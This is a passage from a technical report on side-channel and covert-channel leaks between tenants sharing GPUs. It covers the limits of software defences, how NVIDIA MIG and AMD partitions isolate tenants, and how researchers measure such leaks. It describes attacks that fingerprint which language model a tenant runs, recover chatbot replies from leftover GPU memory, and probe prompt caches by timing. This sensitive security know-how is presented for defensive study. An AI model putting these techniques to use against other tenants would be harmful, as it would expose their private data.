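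The attacks in the previous section show that their target GPUs do not flush in this way. Invalidate+Compare found its modified lines still in the L2 cache after the victim's turn on three GeForce cards, and Jin and colleagues found their entries still in the TLB of an A10.

The closest existing feature is in AMD's GPU driver. According to *AMDGPU Process Isolation* in the Linux kernel documentation, the driver can run GPU jobs one at a time and clear the registers and a fast scratch memory inside each compute unit between jobs. The documentation doesn't list caches or TLBs among the things cleared, so a timing attack on them would presumably still work. Flushing also doesn't help when tenants run at the same time, as they do under MPS and MIG.

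Page colouring works poorly on GPUs because their pages are large. With sixteen ways and 2 MB pages, the formula gives the H100's L2 cache 50/(16 × 2), or about 1.6 colours. A single page reaches up to two-thirds of the sets, so two tenants' pages are bound to collide. With 64 KB pages there would be about 50 colours, but the driver would also have to account for the undocumented hash that spreads addresses over the slices. NVIDIA knows the hash, so it could do this.

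None of NVIDIA's four sharing modes colours pages. MIG separates the L2 cache more simply, by giving each instance whole slices of it. Colouring couldn't protect TLBs in any case, because the virtual address determines where an entry is placed, and a program can partly control its own virtual addresses.

Padding would have to cover the length of each tenant's turn as well as the switch between turns. Kim and colleagues could identify neural networks and websites because a program that finishes early gives up the rest of its turn. A scheduler that kept the GPU idle until the turn was over would stop them. But a tenant that needs 0.5 milliseconds of a 2-millisecond turn would then leave the GPU idle for three-quarters of it, and GPUs are shared to avoid such idle time.

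An attacker could get around a coarser clock in several ways, though it looks less burdensome than any of these measures. It would also require NVIDIA to change the cycle counter that every GPU program can read. If the counter advanced only once per microsecond, the attacker could time a long series of reads together. A miss on the H800 takes about 170 nanoseconds longer than a hit, so six extra misses would be enough to see. The attacker could average out random errors in the clock, although ten times as much noise would require about a hundred times as many measurements.

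The CPU half of a GPU program also has a clock, and Invalidate+Compare doesn't need one because it checks which value a read returns. Ge and colleagues judged that denying attackers access to real time is infeasible except in extremely constrained settings, and a shared GPU on which customers run their own code is not such a setting.

### Why software can't divide a busy link

Contention is harder to remove than stored state because it leaves nothing to flush. When two requests reach a link at once, a circuit called an arbiter selects which goes first, and it makes a new selection every few nanoseconds or faster. Software can limit how much traffic a tenant sends over a longer period, but it can't control each selection.

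Suppose a link carries one request per cycle, and software limits each of two tenants to 500 requests in every 1,000 cycles. The victim sends all 500 of its requests in the first 500 cycles. If an attacker sends a few requests throughout the 1,000 cycles, they will often be delayed in the first half and never in the second. The attacker can therefore tell when the victim was active, even though both tenants stayed within their limits.

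To hide the victim's use of the link, the arbiter would have to reserve alternate cycles for each tenant and leave the unused ones empty. The attacker's requests would then take the same time whatever the victim did, but a tenant working alone would get only half the link's bandwidth. This is essentially the fixed pattern Lampson had in mind, enforced by the hardware.

By 2018, Intel had introduced a control for memory bandwidth, but Ge and colleagues dismissed it as a defence against covert channels because its limits are only approximate. Processors in 2018 did not offer strict time slots, and Ge, Yarom and Heiser expected these to slow a system considerably.

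Software is even less involved in arbitration on a GPU. The driver handles the kernel launch, and then thousands of threads send requests directly into the crossbar. If the chip supports it, software can sometimes keep tenants from sharing an arbiter by assigning them different hardware, such as separate memory controllers. It cannot do this when all tenants share one PCIe connection to the host.

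In 2018, Ge and colleagues thought shared bandwidth mattered mainly for covert channels, because they found it hard to see how anyone could use bandwidth alone to spy on an unwilling victim. Researchers have since done this on GPUs, including through a host-memory channel that crosses process, container and user boundaries.

### A partitioned cache and an open TLB

Dividing one component helps only if the attacker can't use another. Intel processors were an early example. Many use hyperthreading, which lets one core run two programs at once with shared caches and TLBs. Intel also introduced Cache Allocation Technology, which reserves some ways of the last-level cache for one program and the rest for another.

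*Translation Leak-aside Buffer* (Gras, Razavi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this cache partition would protect a secret key. Its attack, TLBleed, targeted a program that signs data with a 256-bit key. The program performs one operation for every bit of the key and a second operation if the bit is 1. The two operations use memory differently.

A TLB reveals memory use only at the level of 4 KB pages, which seemed too coarse to reveal a key, so the researchers recorded how activity in one TLB set changed over time. They monitored a single signature for 2 milliseconds, and a classifier separated the two operations. A short search corrected the remaining mistakes, and the analysis took about 17 seconds.

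Gras and colleagues recovered the complete key in 98.2% of 500 trials on an Intel Broadwell server without the cache partition, and in 96.0% with the cache divided between attacker and victim. The partition made almost no difference because the attack didn't depend on the cache. The attack required a version of the signing code that the code's developers had not written to resist timing attacks.

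Dividing the TLB in software would be awkward. The first-level data TLB on these chips has 16 sets, and consecutive pages go to consecutive sets. A program limited to eight sets could not have an unbroken stretch of memory longer than eight pages, or 32 KB, and almost all programs rely on much longer ones. Gras and colleagues concluded that hardware partitioning was the easier solution. Zhang and Allen's group later found that MIG also divides the cache but leaves the TLB shared.

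An attacker may still be able to reach a partitioned cache indirectly. Van Schaik, Giuffrida and colleagues observed that software cache partitions restrict only the attacker's own CPU instructions. The memory management unit also uses the cache when it walks page tables, so their attack used that unit to read the cache instead. seL4 happens to block this attack because it colours the page tables along with everything else.

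### Where software does help

An operator can always refuse to put two tenants on the same hardware. *TLBleed* (Gras, 2018), a set of slides about the attack, reports that Intel dismissed the finding, whereas the developers of the OpenBSD operating system turned hyperthreading off. Separating tenants works even against channels that nobody has discovered yet, as long as the separation covers the hardware involved. For example, two tenants on separate GPUs may still share a host. Separation also gives up some or all of the savings from sharing.

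Developers can also protect a program by making it behave the same way whatever its secrets are. This is standard practice in cryptography, but it is easy to get wrong. An old version of libgcrypt, a widely used encryption library, performed a multiplication only when a bit of the key was 1. Its developers changed the code to multiply every time and ignore the result for a 0. But the code still swapped two memory pointers when the bit was 1, and TLBleed could detect the swap in the TLB. From one recording, Gras and colleagues reconstructed 92% of a 1,024-bit RSA key on average. The developers had already improved the code again by then. Tools can make such changes automatically, but the programs then run several times slower.

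The equivalent for a language model would require much more computation. To hide the length of its answers, a service would have to keep generating up to a fixed maximum after each answer is complete. A 200-token answer padded to 1,000 tokens takes about five times as many decoding steps. To stop sparse attention from revealing which parts of a text matter, the model would have to read the whole key-value cache for every token, which removes the benefit of sparsity. These measures make more sense for a short operation with a valuable secret than for everything a tenant runs.

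Some leaks on shared GPUs do not depend on timing, and software can fix them completely. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found that GPUs from several manufacturers did not clear local memory, the scratch memory in each compute unit, between programs, so the next program could read what was left there. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, a single kernel launch could collect about 5.5 MB.

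A victim running a model with 7 billion parameters leaked 181 MB per query. The input to the model's last layer was small enough to fit into local memory, so an attacker with a copy of the same public model could repeat the final calculation and recover the answer. The demonstration reproduced a chatbot's reply with only small errors. By comparison, SPARLEAK had to use trained classifiers to infer words from patterns of memory use.

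The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and some from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their devices were not affected. Sorensen and Khlaaf suspected that NVIDIA's GPUs were unaffected because earlier research had revealed similar leaks in them. Qualcomm and Imagination released software fixes, and Apple confirmed fixes in its newer processors.

According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the company began releasing its own fix in May 2024. The fix is an operating mode that keeps processes from running in parallel and clears registers between them, like the driver feature described above. It is off by default, so an operator who rents out AMD GPUs has to turn it on. AMD expects it to slow machines that would otherwise run several processes at once.

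Prompt caching can also leak information between customers through a delay that software creates. Programs that serve language models often keep the key-value cache of a recent prompt so they can skip prefill when another prompt begins with the same text. If all customers share these caches, an attacker can submit a guess and time the first token of the answer. A quick response suggests that someone else has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

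The attacker measures time here, as in a hardware attack, but the serving program controls whether stored work is reused. Its developers can close the leak by letting each customer reuse only work stored from their own prompts. The program must then repeat some computation when different customers send the same text, such as a common set of instructions.

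## Checking what Multi-Instance GPU divides and what it leaves shared

Software has little control over a GPU's caches and links, so MIG divides them in hardware. On its MIG product page, NVIDIA describes each instance as "fully isolated with its own high-bandwidth memory, cache, and compute cores". That claim is too broad for a single experiment to test, so a reader has to check, for each hardware resource, whether NVIDIA documents a division of it, whether anyone has looked for leaks across that division, and on which generation of GPU.

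A single resource may need more than one test, because a program that can't evict its neighbour's cache lines may still be able to delay the neighbour, for example by issuing a command that takes effect in every part of the cache at once.

### Building an instance from slices

An H100 in MIG mode has seven SM slices and eight memory slices. The MIG User Guide (NVIDIA, 2024) defines an SM slice as roughly a seventh of the available SMs, and a memory slice as roughly an eighth of the GPU's memory, along with the matching memory controllers and L2 cache. An administrator combines slices by choosing from a fixed list of profiles, such as 2g.20gb, which has two SM slices and 20 GB of memory.

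The table shows how three tenants could share an 80 GB H100. The shares come from NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles*, and the cache sizes assume an even division of the H100's 50 MB.

| Profile | SM slices | Memory slices | Memory | L2 cache | Copy engines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4g.40gb | 4 | 4 | 40 GB | 25 MB | 4 |
| 2g.20gb | 2 | 2 | 20 GB | 12.5 MB | 2 |
| 1g.10gb | 1 | 1 | 10 GB | 6.25 MB | 1 |
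| Left over | 0 | 1 | 10 GB | 6.25 MB | 1 |

The SM slices run out first, which leaves one memory slice idle. The H100 also has a 1g.20gb profile, which pairs one SM slice with two memory slices. NVIDIA lists it with a quarter of the memory but only an eighth of the L2 cache, although each memory slice should come with its own cache. On the newer B200, the equivalent profile gets a quarter of both. The same NVIDIA page lists a 10 GB instance as having an eighth of the memory on a 40 GB A100, which must be an error. The documentation therefore doesn't settle how much cache a 1g.20gb instance has on the H100, though a tenant could measure it.

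In this report, "instance" means a GPU instance, which is made up of the slices described above. An administrator can divide a GPU instance further into compute instances, which have their own SM slices but share the GPU instance's memory, L2 cache and copy engines. The 4g.40gb instance in the table could hold four compute instances, all using the same 25 MB of cache. Prime+Probe needs only a shared cache, so it should work between them much as it does on an undivided GPU. Tenants who distrust each other therefore need separate GPU instances.

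Even then, an operator may put several customers in one GPU instance. According to NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU*, up to three virtual machines can take turns on each of four instances on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, so up to twelve can share one card. Processes can also share an instance through MPS. A tenant who knows that MIG is on therefore still needs to ask who else uses the same GPU instance.

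### Performance guarantees and security claims

NVIDIA states in the guide that each instance has "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". It lists crossbar ports, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and DRAM address buses as belonging to one instance alone. NVIDIA gives the same list in an article on the A100.

Both texts describe the division as a performance guarantee. A tenant should get the same throughput and latency even if a neighbour is overloading its own cache and memory. Perfectly constant latency would also defeat timing attacks, but a performance guarantee can tolerate small deviations that a security guarantee can't. Gu and colleagues built an attack on a 0.7% slowdown in reads, which is too small for any customer to complain about.

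The phrase "entire memory system" also covers more than the list that follows it. The list doesn't mention TLBs, which hold the address translations that memory reads need. It also omits the PCIe link to the host, the card's power supply, and the driver and firmware that serve every instance. A tenant has no documented promise of isolation for anything the list omits, though an omission doesn't prove that instances share the resource.

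NVIDIA's explicit claim about cache attacks comes from its material on confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data in use from a machine's operator and other tenants. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the threats that the H100's confidential mode addresses. According to Gu and colleagues, a figure in this white paper lists cache attacks among the threats mitigated, and NVIDIA says that Hopper also mitigates the TLB side channel.

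The white paper's text on side channels covers routes other than cache timing. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the server's remote-management processor from reaching tenant data, closes a hardware debugging port and disables performance counters. None of these measures prevents a program from timing its own memory reads. If confidential mode does stop cache attacks between tenants, the protection must come from MIG's partitioning or from hardware the text does not describe.

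### The eviction test

Gu and colleagues tested the division of the L2 cache on an H100 with two instances. A detector program in one instance ran Invalidate+Compare on every set in its part of the cache, while a program in the other instance tried to disturb it with reads, writes and atomic operations, including some that missed in the cache. They also tried kernel launches, memory management and creating and destroying contexts, and repeated the check 1,000 times for each kind of activity.

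Reads, writes, atomic operations, kernel launches and memory management never evicted a cache line in the detector's instance. This is a substantial improvement over the other ways of sharing a GPU, because an attacker who relies on such evictions has nothing to observe from another instance.

The one exception occurred when the other program repeatedly destroyed contexts, which made the detector lose every line in every set. Gu and colleagues varied the number of instances and which instance each program ran in, and found that destroying a context in any instance flushes the L2 cache of the whole GPU. The flush reveals little about an ordinary victim, because a program usually creates its context when it starts and destroys it when it ends. Two cooperating programs could presumably use the flush to signal to each other, though slowly.

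The flush also shows that dividing the cache between instances doesn't fully isolate them. Ordinary reads and writes stay within an instance's part of the cache, but the driver can issue operations that apply to the whole chip. Memory barriers, which force earlier memory operations to finish before later ones begin, also cross the boundary between instances.

### The resources one by one

The table compares NVIDIA's documentation with the results of tests across instances. The last column gives the GPU generation the researchers tested, because a result for Ampere, the A100's generation, may not hold for Hopper or Blackwell.

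| Resource | Documented as divided? | Result across instances | Generation tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMs and their L1 caches | Yes | Outside Gu and colleagues' tests | – |
| Lines stored in the L2 cache | Yes | No evictions, except when a context ends (Gu and colleagues) | Hopper |
| Memory barriers in the L2 cache | Not mentioned | Barriers in one instance slow some reads in another (Gu and colleagues) | Ampere, Hopper |
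| Crossbar ports, memory controllers, DRAM channels | Yes | A neighbour's reads and writes add no L2 requests; delay not measured (Gu and colleagues) | Hopper |
| TLBs | Not in the MIG guide's list; NVIDIA says Hopper mitigates the leak | Instances share a TLB (Zhang and Allen's group) | Ampere |
| Copy engines and video decoders | Yes, by profile | Outside Gu and colleagues' tests | – |
| Access counters for CPU memory | Not in the list | Instances share them (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | Hopper (GH200) |
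| PCIe link to the host | Not in the list | Instances share it, and earlier attacks exploited this (Gu and colleagues) | Applies to any card with one link |

Most of the known leaks involve something that NVIDIA never listed as divided. Memory barriers are harder to classify because they act on the L2 cache, which NVIDIA did list. Multi-Instance GPU keeps the cache lines separate, as documented, but doesn't separate operations on the cache.

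The evidence for the crossbar and memory controllers row is weaker than the evidence for the stored lines row. Gu and colleagues ran a profiler in one instance and found that its count of L2 requests didn't change when a neighbouring instance performed reads, writes and atomic operations. That suggests the requests stay in their own partition, but a request count wouldn't show a slight delay on shared wiring.

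### No confidential MIG yet

NVIDIA planned from the start to combine MIG with confidential computing. In its design, the CPU encrypts a virtual machine's memory, the GPU encrypts what it sends over PCIe, and hardware firewalls keep the host out of most GPU memory. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a set of slides from an NVIDIA conference, extends this design to shared GPUs. Each tenant would have a confidential virtual machine and a confidential MIG instance, and turning on confidential computing would add hardware protections between instances. The slides say only that these protections prevent "memory attacks".

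Nertney listed three ways to assign GPU resources to a confidential virtual machine: a whole GPU, several GPUs, or part of one through Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Every H100 was to support all three. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA released drivers for the first in February 2024 and for the second in February 2025, but still had no driver for confidential MIG when they wrote their paper.

The August 2025 edition of the white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, omits the third option. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) list only modes that assign one or more whole GPUs to a single virtual machine, and add that virtual machines do not share these GPUs. A user noticed the change and asked about it on NVIDIA's forum, in a thread titled *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*. The person who replied suggested that the hardware might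 support the combination but hadn't tried it.

On this evidence, a customer can have an instance of a shared GPU or a whole confidential GPU, but not a confidential instance. The claim that confidential mode mitigates cache attacks is therefore untested on shared GPUs, where it matters most. Gu and colleagues attacked ordinary MIG, so it is unknown whether the planned protections would have stopped them. A customer who takes a whole confidential GPU avoids this uncertainty because no other tenant runs on the chip at the same time.

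### Blackwell and later chips

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, also supports MIG. NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists up to seven instances on the B200 and GB200, four on the RTX PRO 6000 and two on the RTX PRO 5000. NVIDIA's *MIG on DGX Station* explains how to divide a B300, and the product page names Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

The two RTX PRO cards also offer profiles that support graphics, so MIG is an option for virtual desktops and games like those that Jin, Guo and Zhang attacked.

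It is less clear whether Blackwell isolates instances better. NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues that the new chips have stronger MIG isolation, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of the memory-barrier attack, but the researchers did not test a Blackwell GPU. A lower ratio slows the attack but does not necessarily stop it.

Blackwell's data-centre GPUs also have a new internal boundary between two dies, each with its own L2 slices and memory controllers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs*, found that a read from memory attached to the other die took 193 nanoseconds longer on a B300. They also note that NVIDIA documents a layout with two MIG instances of 70 SMs each, the same number that its software exposes on each die. If each instance occupies one die, the two tenants might share less wiring than tenants on the same die. With seven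 instances, some tenants would have to share a die.

The researchers could not turn MIG on in their test environment, so they didn't confirm where the instances lie. When a program asks for memory on a particular die, the driver maps it one 2 MB page at a time. In their measurements, the driver spent 77–87% of each call on barriers and TLB invalidations that affect the full chip. If these operations also reach every instance when MIG is on, which they could not test, one tenant might be able to detect another's memory allocations.

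### AMD's partitions on the MI300X

AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies, which sit in pairs on four base dies. According to AMD's *GPU partitioning*, an administrator can present the chip as one, two, four or eight logical GPUs. In the eight-way mode, called CPX, each compute die becomes its own logical GPU. AMD recommends partitioning for "multi-tenant deployments and workload isolation".

*AMD Instinct MI300X Generative AI Accelerator and Platform Architecture*, a conference presentation by Smith and Alla (2024), shows a private 4 MB L2 cache on each compute die, so programs on different dies shouldn't be able to evict each other's L2 lines. But the GPU has a single 256 MB Infinity Cache behind the L2 caches, and AMD does not describe a division of it between partitions.

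Administrators configure memory separately from compute. The NPS1 setting spreads data across all eight memory stacks, so every partition uses every stack. NPS4 keeps data in the two stacks attached to the local base die, but in CPX mode two partitions still share those stacks. AMD says a compute die can use the base die's full bandwidth, about 1 TB per second, when the other compute die on it is idle. A tenant could therefore probably tell from its own bandwidth when its neighbour is busy.

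Four partitions with NPS4 come closer to MIG, since each has a base die and two memory stacks to itself. All partitions still share the GPU's PCIe bandwidth and thermal budget. Unless the operator blocks access, the tenant in the first partition can also read measurements for the whole GPU, including the combined power use of all tenants. Tenants in the other partitions can read only their own partition's measurements.

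Smith and Alla say that the hardware keeps one virtual machine from accessing another's information or state. This claim does not cover what one machine can learn about another from timing.

Gu and colleagues had no AMD GPU to test their attack on, so they reported it to AMD. The company investigated internally and told them it planned a security brief advising customers to follow established practices against side channels. AMD's *Security is a Priority* says that a brief doesn't necessarily mean its products are affected, so AMD's response doesn't establish whether memory barriers cross partitions on the MI300X.

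## How researchers find and measure a leak between instances

Anyone with access to an MI300X could test whether memory barriers cross its partitions. Researchers who study MIG follow much the same procedure each time. They choose a resource that instances might share, disturb it from one instance and look for an effect in another. If they find an effect, they check whether an ordinary tenant could detect it too, look for its cause and measure how much information gets through. A mistake at any stage can hide a leak or make a small one look larger than it is.

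### Choosing what to test

Researchers usually start with NVIDIA's manuals, which list the hardware that is divided between instances. Any resource missing from the list may still be shared. But the manuals rarely explain how the hardware works. Nazaraliyev and colleagues learned more from patent documents, which describe a limited pool of access counters that the GPU assigns to regions of memory and reassigns when the pool runs out. They could then test whether two instances draw on the same pool by checking whether heavy use in one takes counters away from the other. They learned when the counters reset from the source code of NVIDIA's open driver.

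A patent may differ from the product a company sells, and these patents left open whether the GPU assigned counters by virtual or physical address. To find out, the researchers turned off the randomisation of virtual addresses. If the counters followed virtual addresses, repeated runs should then have behaved identically. The results still varied, so the counters had to follow physical addresses.

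Gu and colleagues had no such description. The L2 cache was on NVIDIA's list of divided hardware, so they tested operations ranging from ordinary reads to driver calls for side effects outside the partition. A broad search takes longer, but it can find leaks that nobody had reason to suspect.

### A detector, a stressor and an idle baseline

The basic experiment needs two programs. A detector runs in one instance and measures some aspect of its own work, while a stressor in another instance repeats a single activity, such as copying memory. Researchers also run the detector with the other instance idle to get a baseline.

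Gu and colleagues first used a detector that only counted upwards in a loop. It barely used the L2 cache, so a large number of L2 requests had to come from somewhere else. NVIDIA's profiler, which reads hardware performance counters, recorded about 2,000 requests while the other instance was idle and about 43,000 while a stressor program there launched kernels. Each stressor performed only one activity, so the researchers could tell which activities raised the count.

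Timing experiments between MIG instances or separate GPUs need a baseline measured at almost the same moment as the test, because timings can drift. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaks between separate GPUs. Its detector's idle read time drifted by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, while the effect under study was about 80 nanoseconds.

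Comparing readings from different times therefore gave poor results. The researchers cancelled the drift by measuring the idle and active states in back-to-back pairs. They also randomized the order of the conditions so that a steady drift would not favour one of them.

### What an ordinary tenant can observe

Tenants normally can't use the profiler, so an effect seen there doesn't by itself demonstrate an attack. Privileged tools are still useful for studying the hardware. Nazaraliyev and colleagues modified NVIDIA's driver so that a page got its old physical address back after moving to the GPU and returning, which let them test the same counter repeatedly. A tenant couldn't modify the driver, so the researchers had to develop a different method for the attack itself.

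When Gu and colleagues replaced the profiler with a timer, they could easily have missed the leak. The detector's reads slowed noticeably only once it ran about 1,000 threads in parallel. The slowdown peaked at about 12,000 threads and then shrank a little. Even at that peak, kernel launches in the other instance slowed ordinary reads by only 0.6% on average, and readings with and without the stressor overlapped.

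The researchers then tried a read instruction with stricter ordering rules. It slowed by a similar 0.7%, but its timing was steady enough to separate the two sets of readings clearly. An attacker needs an effect that is large compared with the noise, even if it is tiny compared with the read time. Anyone who had tried only ordinary reads with a hundred threads would probably have reported no leak.

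### Finding the cause

A difference between the idle and active states can have several explanations. Control experiments narrow them down by changing one thing at a time.

As one kind of control, researchers switch the suspected component off and back on. Song and colleagues suspected the IOMMU, the unit on the host that translates memory addresses for devices. The victim's traffic slowed the detector's reads by 70 to 79 nanoseconds in two runs with the IOMMU on, but the slowdown disappeared in a run between them with it off. They needed the second run with it on to check that the slowdown had not disappeared for an unrelated reason.

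The researchers also confirmed that the switch had worked, since the idle read time fell by 116 nanoseconds with the IOMMU off and rose again afterwards. In another test they requested larger memory pages and saw no change. They called that result inconclusive because they couldn't tell whether the IOMMU had used larger pages.

As another kind of control, researchers vary one property of the workload. Song and colleagues kept the victim's traffic at 4 GB per second and changed only how much memory it covered. The detector slowed clearly when the traffic covered a large region but not when it covered a small one, so bandwidth alone could not explain the leak.

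Gu and colleagues made an even smaller change, varying only the scope of the memory barriers that their stressor executed in a loop. A barrier's scope is how much of the system it has to cover. Barriers that covered the GPU or the whole system affected the other instance, but barriers limited to one block of threads did not. The programs were otherwise the same, so the loop itself could not have caused the effect.

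Researchers can also move the workload. When Song and colleagues placed the victim's data behind a different memory controller from the detector's, the slowdown dropped from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. The same drop would have occurred if the victim had stopped working. To rule this out, they moved the detector to the victim's controller and measured a slowdown of 381 nanoseconds.

Control experiments rarely rule out all but one explanation. For example, turning off the IOMMU also changes other parts of the path between a GPU and memory, so the researchers present their proposed mechanism as an inference.

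### Measuring the channel with a cooperating sender

Researchers build a covert channel to measure how much information an effect can carry. They know the message, so they can count the bits that the receiver gets wrong. The share of wrong bits is the bit error rate, *e*.

Channel capacity combines the error rate with the raw transmission rate *R*, in bits per second:

C = R(1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

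H is the binary entropy function, which measures how uncertain the receiver remains about each bit. It is 0 when there are no errors and 1 when half the bits are wrong, which is no better than guessing.

Suppose an invented channel sends 2,000 bits per second and 5% arrive wrong. H(0.05) is about 0.286, so the capacity is 2,000 × 0.714, or 1,427 bits per second. An error rate of 5% costs 29% of the speed because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong, and the sender has to add redundant bits to correct them. Sending faster leaves less time to measure each bit, so the error rate rises:

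| Raw rate (bits per second) | Bit error rate | Capacity (bits per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 919 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 1,427 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 1,112 |

Researchers usually report the highest capacity from a series like this. That capacity applies only to the sender and receiver they tested, and a better pair might reach a higher one on the same hardware.

The formula assumes that every bit arrives in its place and that errors are independent and equally likely for zeros and ones. But a receiver on a busy GPU can miss a bit or count one twice. Suppose the sender transmits 10110100 and the receiver misses the third bit, recording 1010100. The Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ, is three over the first seven bits. The edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, is one.

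Both measures can make the formula misleading. If a receiver loses one bit near the start of a long random message, about half the later positions no longer match, and Hamming distance gives a capacity near zero for a channel that works well. Edit distance can overstate capacity. Two unrelated long random messages typically differ by only about 30%, so the formula would give a receiver that guesses every bit a capacity of more than a tenth of the raw rate. In *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, an audit of how researchers evaluate such attacks, Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (2026) found both measures in use, and some papers that never explained their error rate.

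Averaging the error rate over successful and failed runs can also understate how much data a channel carries. Nazaraliyev and colleagues built one channel that reached about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but only about half of its runs succeeded. Suppose the invented channel also failed in half its runs, leaving the receiver to guess. The average error rate would be 27.5%, for which the formula gives about 300 bits per second. But half the runs would carry 1,427 bits per second and the other half nothing, an average of about 710. A reader needs both the speed of a successful run and the share of runs that succeed.

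Song and colleagues sent 512 random bits without an error, but the channel's true error rate could still be above zero. By the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* trials means that the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, or about 0.6% here. Three later transmissions at the same speed had error rates of 1% to 2%. The rule accounts for chance within one run but not for changes in the machine between runs.

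### Testing a victim that does not cooperate

Researchers then test a victim that does not cooperate with the attacker, usually by fingerprinting. They record many traces of each known program, train a classifier on some and test it on the rest. Gu and colleagues recorded 300 traces for each of 20 language models and varied the prompts. With only one prompt per model, the classifier might have learned to recognise the length of one answer instead of the model.

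Precision and recall describe how well a classifier recognises one program. Suppose 120 traces come from model A, and the classifier labels 100 traces as A, of which 90 really are. Its precision is 90%, the share of its A labels that are right. Its recall is 75%, the share of A's traces that it found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / 1.65 ≈ 82%

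With several programs, researchers usually calculate F1 for each and report the average, which can hide a few that the classifier hardly recognises.

In some attacks, the attacker answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the victim is active, by comparing each reading with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more activity but causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of active periods detected against the share of idle periods mistaken for active ones, at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen active reading is higher than a randomly chosen idle one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the threshold does no better than guessing. A value well below 0.5 is still useful to the attacker, who can reverse the rule and treat low readings as active.

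An AUC can overstate how well an attack works, because calculating it requires someone to label in advance which readings are active. Song and colleagues measured an AUC of 1.000 in controlled tests with an artificial victim. With a real language model, the AUC fell to 0.888, and to 0.824 on later requests that they had not used to set up the detector.

Researchers usually test fingerprinting classifiers with five-fold cross-validation. They divide the traces into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. This keeps the test traces out of the training data, but both sets generally come from the same machine and often from the same session, so they share quirks that an attacker's training data would not share with a real victim's traces.

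Measured accuracy can depend on how closely the test data resemble the training data. When Song and colleagues tested their detector on requests that came after the training period, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and idle periods, was 88.5%. Mixing earlier and later requests raised the score to 95.6%. Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified 20 language models with up to 94% accuracy in cross-validation. When they trained on one provider's machine and tested on another's, with a different classifier, accuracy was 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing.

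A score may also leave out cases in which the attack never made a guess. Song and colleagues estimated the length of a model's answers almost perfectly whenever their software correctly divided the trace into separate requests. The software did this for six of the nine fresh victim processes they tried with larger models. They counted the other three as failures; leaving them out would have made the attack look much stronger.

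The researchers also compared the attack with a coarse measure of how busy the victim was. With most models, that measure was as good as the attack at sorting answers into short, medium and long.

### When most victims run something else

These fingerprinting tests share the limitation of the earlier website tests: the victim always ran something the classifier knew.

Suppose a classifier must label every trace as one of 20 known models, and it correctly labels 94% of the traces that come from those models. An attacker records 1,000 traces, of which only 100 come from the known models. The classifier labels 94 of those 100 correctly and the other 900 incorrectly, so only 9.4% of its labels are correct.

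A sensible attacker would let the classifier mark traces as "unknown". If 100 of 1,000 traces came from known models and the classifier accepted all of them, plus 10% of the other 900, it would label 190 traces with a model. At 94% accuracy on known models, 94 of those labels would be right, or 49%. In general, if a share *k* of traces comes from known models and the classifier wrongly accepts a share *f* of the rest, the chance that a label is right is 0.94k / (k + (1 − k)f).

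| Share of traces from known models | Accepts all unknown models | Accepts 10% of them | Accepts 1% of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 50% | 47% | 85% | 93% |
| 10% | 9% | 49% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 47% |

The result depends heavily on *f*, which twenty-way accuracy does not measure. Researchers can measure *f* only by testing the classifier on models it was not trained on.

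An attacker would have better odds of identifying a model if a company offered only a few, because nearly every trace would come from a known one. The odds would also improve if a tenant ran the same model all day, giving the attacker many traces to combine. Combining traces removes random mistakes but not systematic ones. If an unknown model launches kernels in much the same rhythm as a known one, the classifier may give it the same wrong label every time.

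### An audit of 83 papers

Fayolle and colleagues examined how well researchers report tests like these. They selected 83 papers on side and covert channels in processors, published between 2014 and 2024 at eight leading security and computer architecture conferences. One researcher checked each paper against a list of 19 flaws, and a second reviewed the result. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

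They found an average of 5.72 full or partial flaws per paper, and every paper had at least one. The table shows some of the flaws. Each percentage covers only the papers to which that flaw could apply.

| Flaw | Papers | Full flaw | Partial flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair comparison with earlier attacks | 52 | 67% | 4% |
| Code or materials missing | 83 | 49% | 24% |
| No measurement under noise | 81 | 37% | 26% |
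| Number of samples missing | 70 | 21% | 21% |
| Test on a single platform | 82 | 21% | 0% |
| No error rate | 82 | 13% | 11% |
| Details of the classifier missing | 25 | 8% | 44% |

A typical unfair comparison is between the speed of a new channel and that of an older one that other researchers measured on different hardware. One channel may appear faster only because it ran on a faster chip. Fayolle and colleagues recommend rerunning the older attack on the same machine, or at least stating that the conditions differ.

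They also advise researchers to report an attack's spatial and temporal resolution. Spatial resolution is the smallest unit the attack can distinguish, such as a single cache set, and temporal resolution is how often it can take a reading. Many papers instead demonstrate an attack on old encryption software with a known weakness, which shows little about how well the attack would work against other targets.

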